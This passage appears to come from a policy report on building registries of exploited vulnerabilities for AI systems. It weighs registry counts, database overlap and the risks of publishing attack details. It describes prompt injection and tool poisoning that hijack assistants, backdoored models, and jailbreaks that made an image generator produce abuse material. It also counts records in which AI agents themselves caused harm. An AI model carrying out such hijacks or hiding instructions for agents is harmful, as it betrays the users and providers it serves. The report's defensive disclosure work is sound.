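To build their registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from CVE advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487. Each of these needed a retrievable source and a quotation that supported it, and a second person then reviewed them all. The team set aside another 52 leads for lack of support.

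Most of the 487 records would not belong on an exploited list. Only 110 concern attacks or attempts in the wild, and 92 of those caused real harm. Another 285 are flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and five of those caused harm. The remaining 92 are failures without an attacker.

The selection also depends on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 75 came from a single security researcher's website. Kumar and colleagues say their counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail or to rank makers.

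A new register would overlap with existing ones. In June 2025, Bieringer and colleagues counted nine databases and collections of AI incidents, ranging from 31 to more than 4,500 entries. The overlap with the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) would be smaller than its name suggests, since Krawczyk and colleagues note that AVID concentrates on flaws from the development of AI systems and does not cover deployment, where attacks take place.

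Techniques are harder to count than products. Researchers use both "tool poisoning" and "tool description injection" for hiding instructions in a tool description that an agent reads, so an editor could easily list one technique twice. NVIDIA's objection to numbering models, that readers would have nothing to fix, applies to techniques too. The objection is weaker for a backdoored model, which a company can find and delete.

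The separate feed is the best of the three for people deciding what to fix, and a label that names affected products would be an easy improvement to the lists they already use. A register of techniques would mostly serve people who build and test AI systems. It would be more useful to them if its editors did not also have to produce a patching list.

### The risks of publishing

False entries are a growing problem even for ordinary software. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the US National Vulnerability Database.

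A list of exploited vulnerabilities is partly protected against invented flaws, because nobody can successfully attack a flaw that does not exist. But AI-written attack code can produce honeypot traffic even if it does not work, so an editor who accepts attempted attacks as evidence might still list an invented flaw.

Laboratory reproduction would catch the error for ordinary software, but it would not settle the matter for a model, because a real attack can fail repeatedly when tested. An editor should therefore hold attacks on models to a higher standard, requiring evidence that at least one attack took effect. If the list accepted attempts, the editor would also have to consider the thousands of hidden instructions on public web pages, most of which are jokes or defences against scraping.

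Mistakes can also damage a company's reputation, and whoever runs the list may have something to gain. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the registry for their paper. Marking a mistaken entry as withdrawn under BCP-07 would remove it from other people's software, but not from news reports.

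Publishing helps attackers most when there is no fix. An entry for a patched Langflow flaw adds little to what they could learn from the advisory. But if an entry included the exact words that hijacked an assistant, another attacker could paste them into an email the same day. Kumar and colleagues publish only short excerpts from their sources and no new attack code. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which gives providers time to prepare. The batches would be useful for testing but would come too late to warn anyone about a current attack.

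An editor could leave out an instruction's text and publish only its replay results, but these also help attackers, because someone who knows how often the instruction works can calculate how many emails to send. It would be safer to publish the earlier success rate only once the provider has made the attack much less reliable.

The editor's private files are a further risk. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and their own reporting tool does not keep the reports it produces. A register that held customers' emails as proof of attacks would attract them even more. Some evidence may also be illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material that a jailbreak made an image generator produce. The editor would have to refuse it and direct the reporter to the authorities.

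Readers may also take a short list as a sign of safety. GCVE warns publishers that a product's absence from exploited lists does not mean it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities. BCP-07 has a separate kind of record for that claim, in which the publisher names the product, the sources it consulted and the date up to which it looked. Even this record would offer little reassurance about an AI assistant, because the usual sources contain few attacks on hosted models. A provider could publish one in good faith without searching its own logs for hijacked assistants.
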